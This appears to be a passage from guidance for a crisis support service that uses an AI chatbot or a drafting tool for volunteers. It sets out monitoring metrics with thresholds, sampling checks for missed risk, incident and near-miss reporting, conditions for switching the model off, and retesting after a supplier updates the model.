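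| Direct chatbot | Users who leave straight after a crisis message | Users who receive one | A quarter above the rate during the supervised launch | Clinical lead rewrites the message |
| Direct chatbot | Users who spend over two hours a day with it for a week | Users active that week | 2% | Clinical lead reviews them and offers contact with a person |
| Helper tool | Faulty drafts caught in practice chats | All faulty drafts planted | Below the break-even rate | Training lead turns off drafts and returns to hints |
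| Helper tool | Drafts sent unchanged within five seconds | All drafts shown | 10% | Supervisor reduces the number of simultaneous chats |
| Helper tool | Serious faults in messages sent | Equal samples from shifts with and without the tool | More with the tool for two months running | Clinical lead suspends the tool |

Reading 200 conversations without an alert each month gives only a rough check for missed risk. If reviewers find none in a month, up to 1.5% of such conversations could still contain it. If they find none in a year, the upper limit falls to about 0.125%.

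Anyone, including users and their families, should be able to report an incident. The report should include the user's words, the model's output, the message sent, the model version and the number of chats open at the time. The duty supervisor should see it during the same shift and the clinical lead within a day. If the model was at fault, the supplier needs to know too. US makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to. No such rule covers helper tools that aren't medical devices, so the contract should require both parties to report incidents to each other promptly.

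With a helper tool, the service can also collect near misses, which are bad drafts that volunteers stopped. These show where the model is weak before anyone is harmed. A direct chatbot produces far fewer near misses, because only its output filters can stop a bad reply before the user reads it.

The service should switch off the model in any of these situations:

- One of its messages has contributed to serious harm, or staff can't yet rule this out.
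- The risk detector or the alert system stops working.
- No supervisor or clinician is on duty.
- The supplier has changed the model or its safety rules, and the service hasn't tested the new version.

Any supervisor on duty should be able to switch the tool off without asking permission. Restarting it should require the clinical lead's written approval. When a helper tool is off, volunteers continue their chats without it. When a chatbot is switched off, staff have to join its open conversations, starting with those that have an alert, and the screen should show the number of a staffed helpline.

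After a supplier updates its model, the count of clean conversations restarts at zero, because 3,000 clean conversations with the old model are weak evidence about the new one. Innolitics notes that a developer can reuse fixed tests of single components, such as a risk detector, but a major update may require new conversations with people. The service should repeat the scripted and simulated tests, then give the new version a small supervised launch while everyone else stays on the old one. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, volunteers should work without the tool and the chatbot should stay closed until then.
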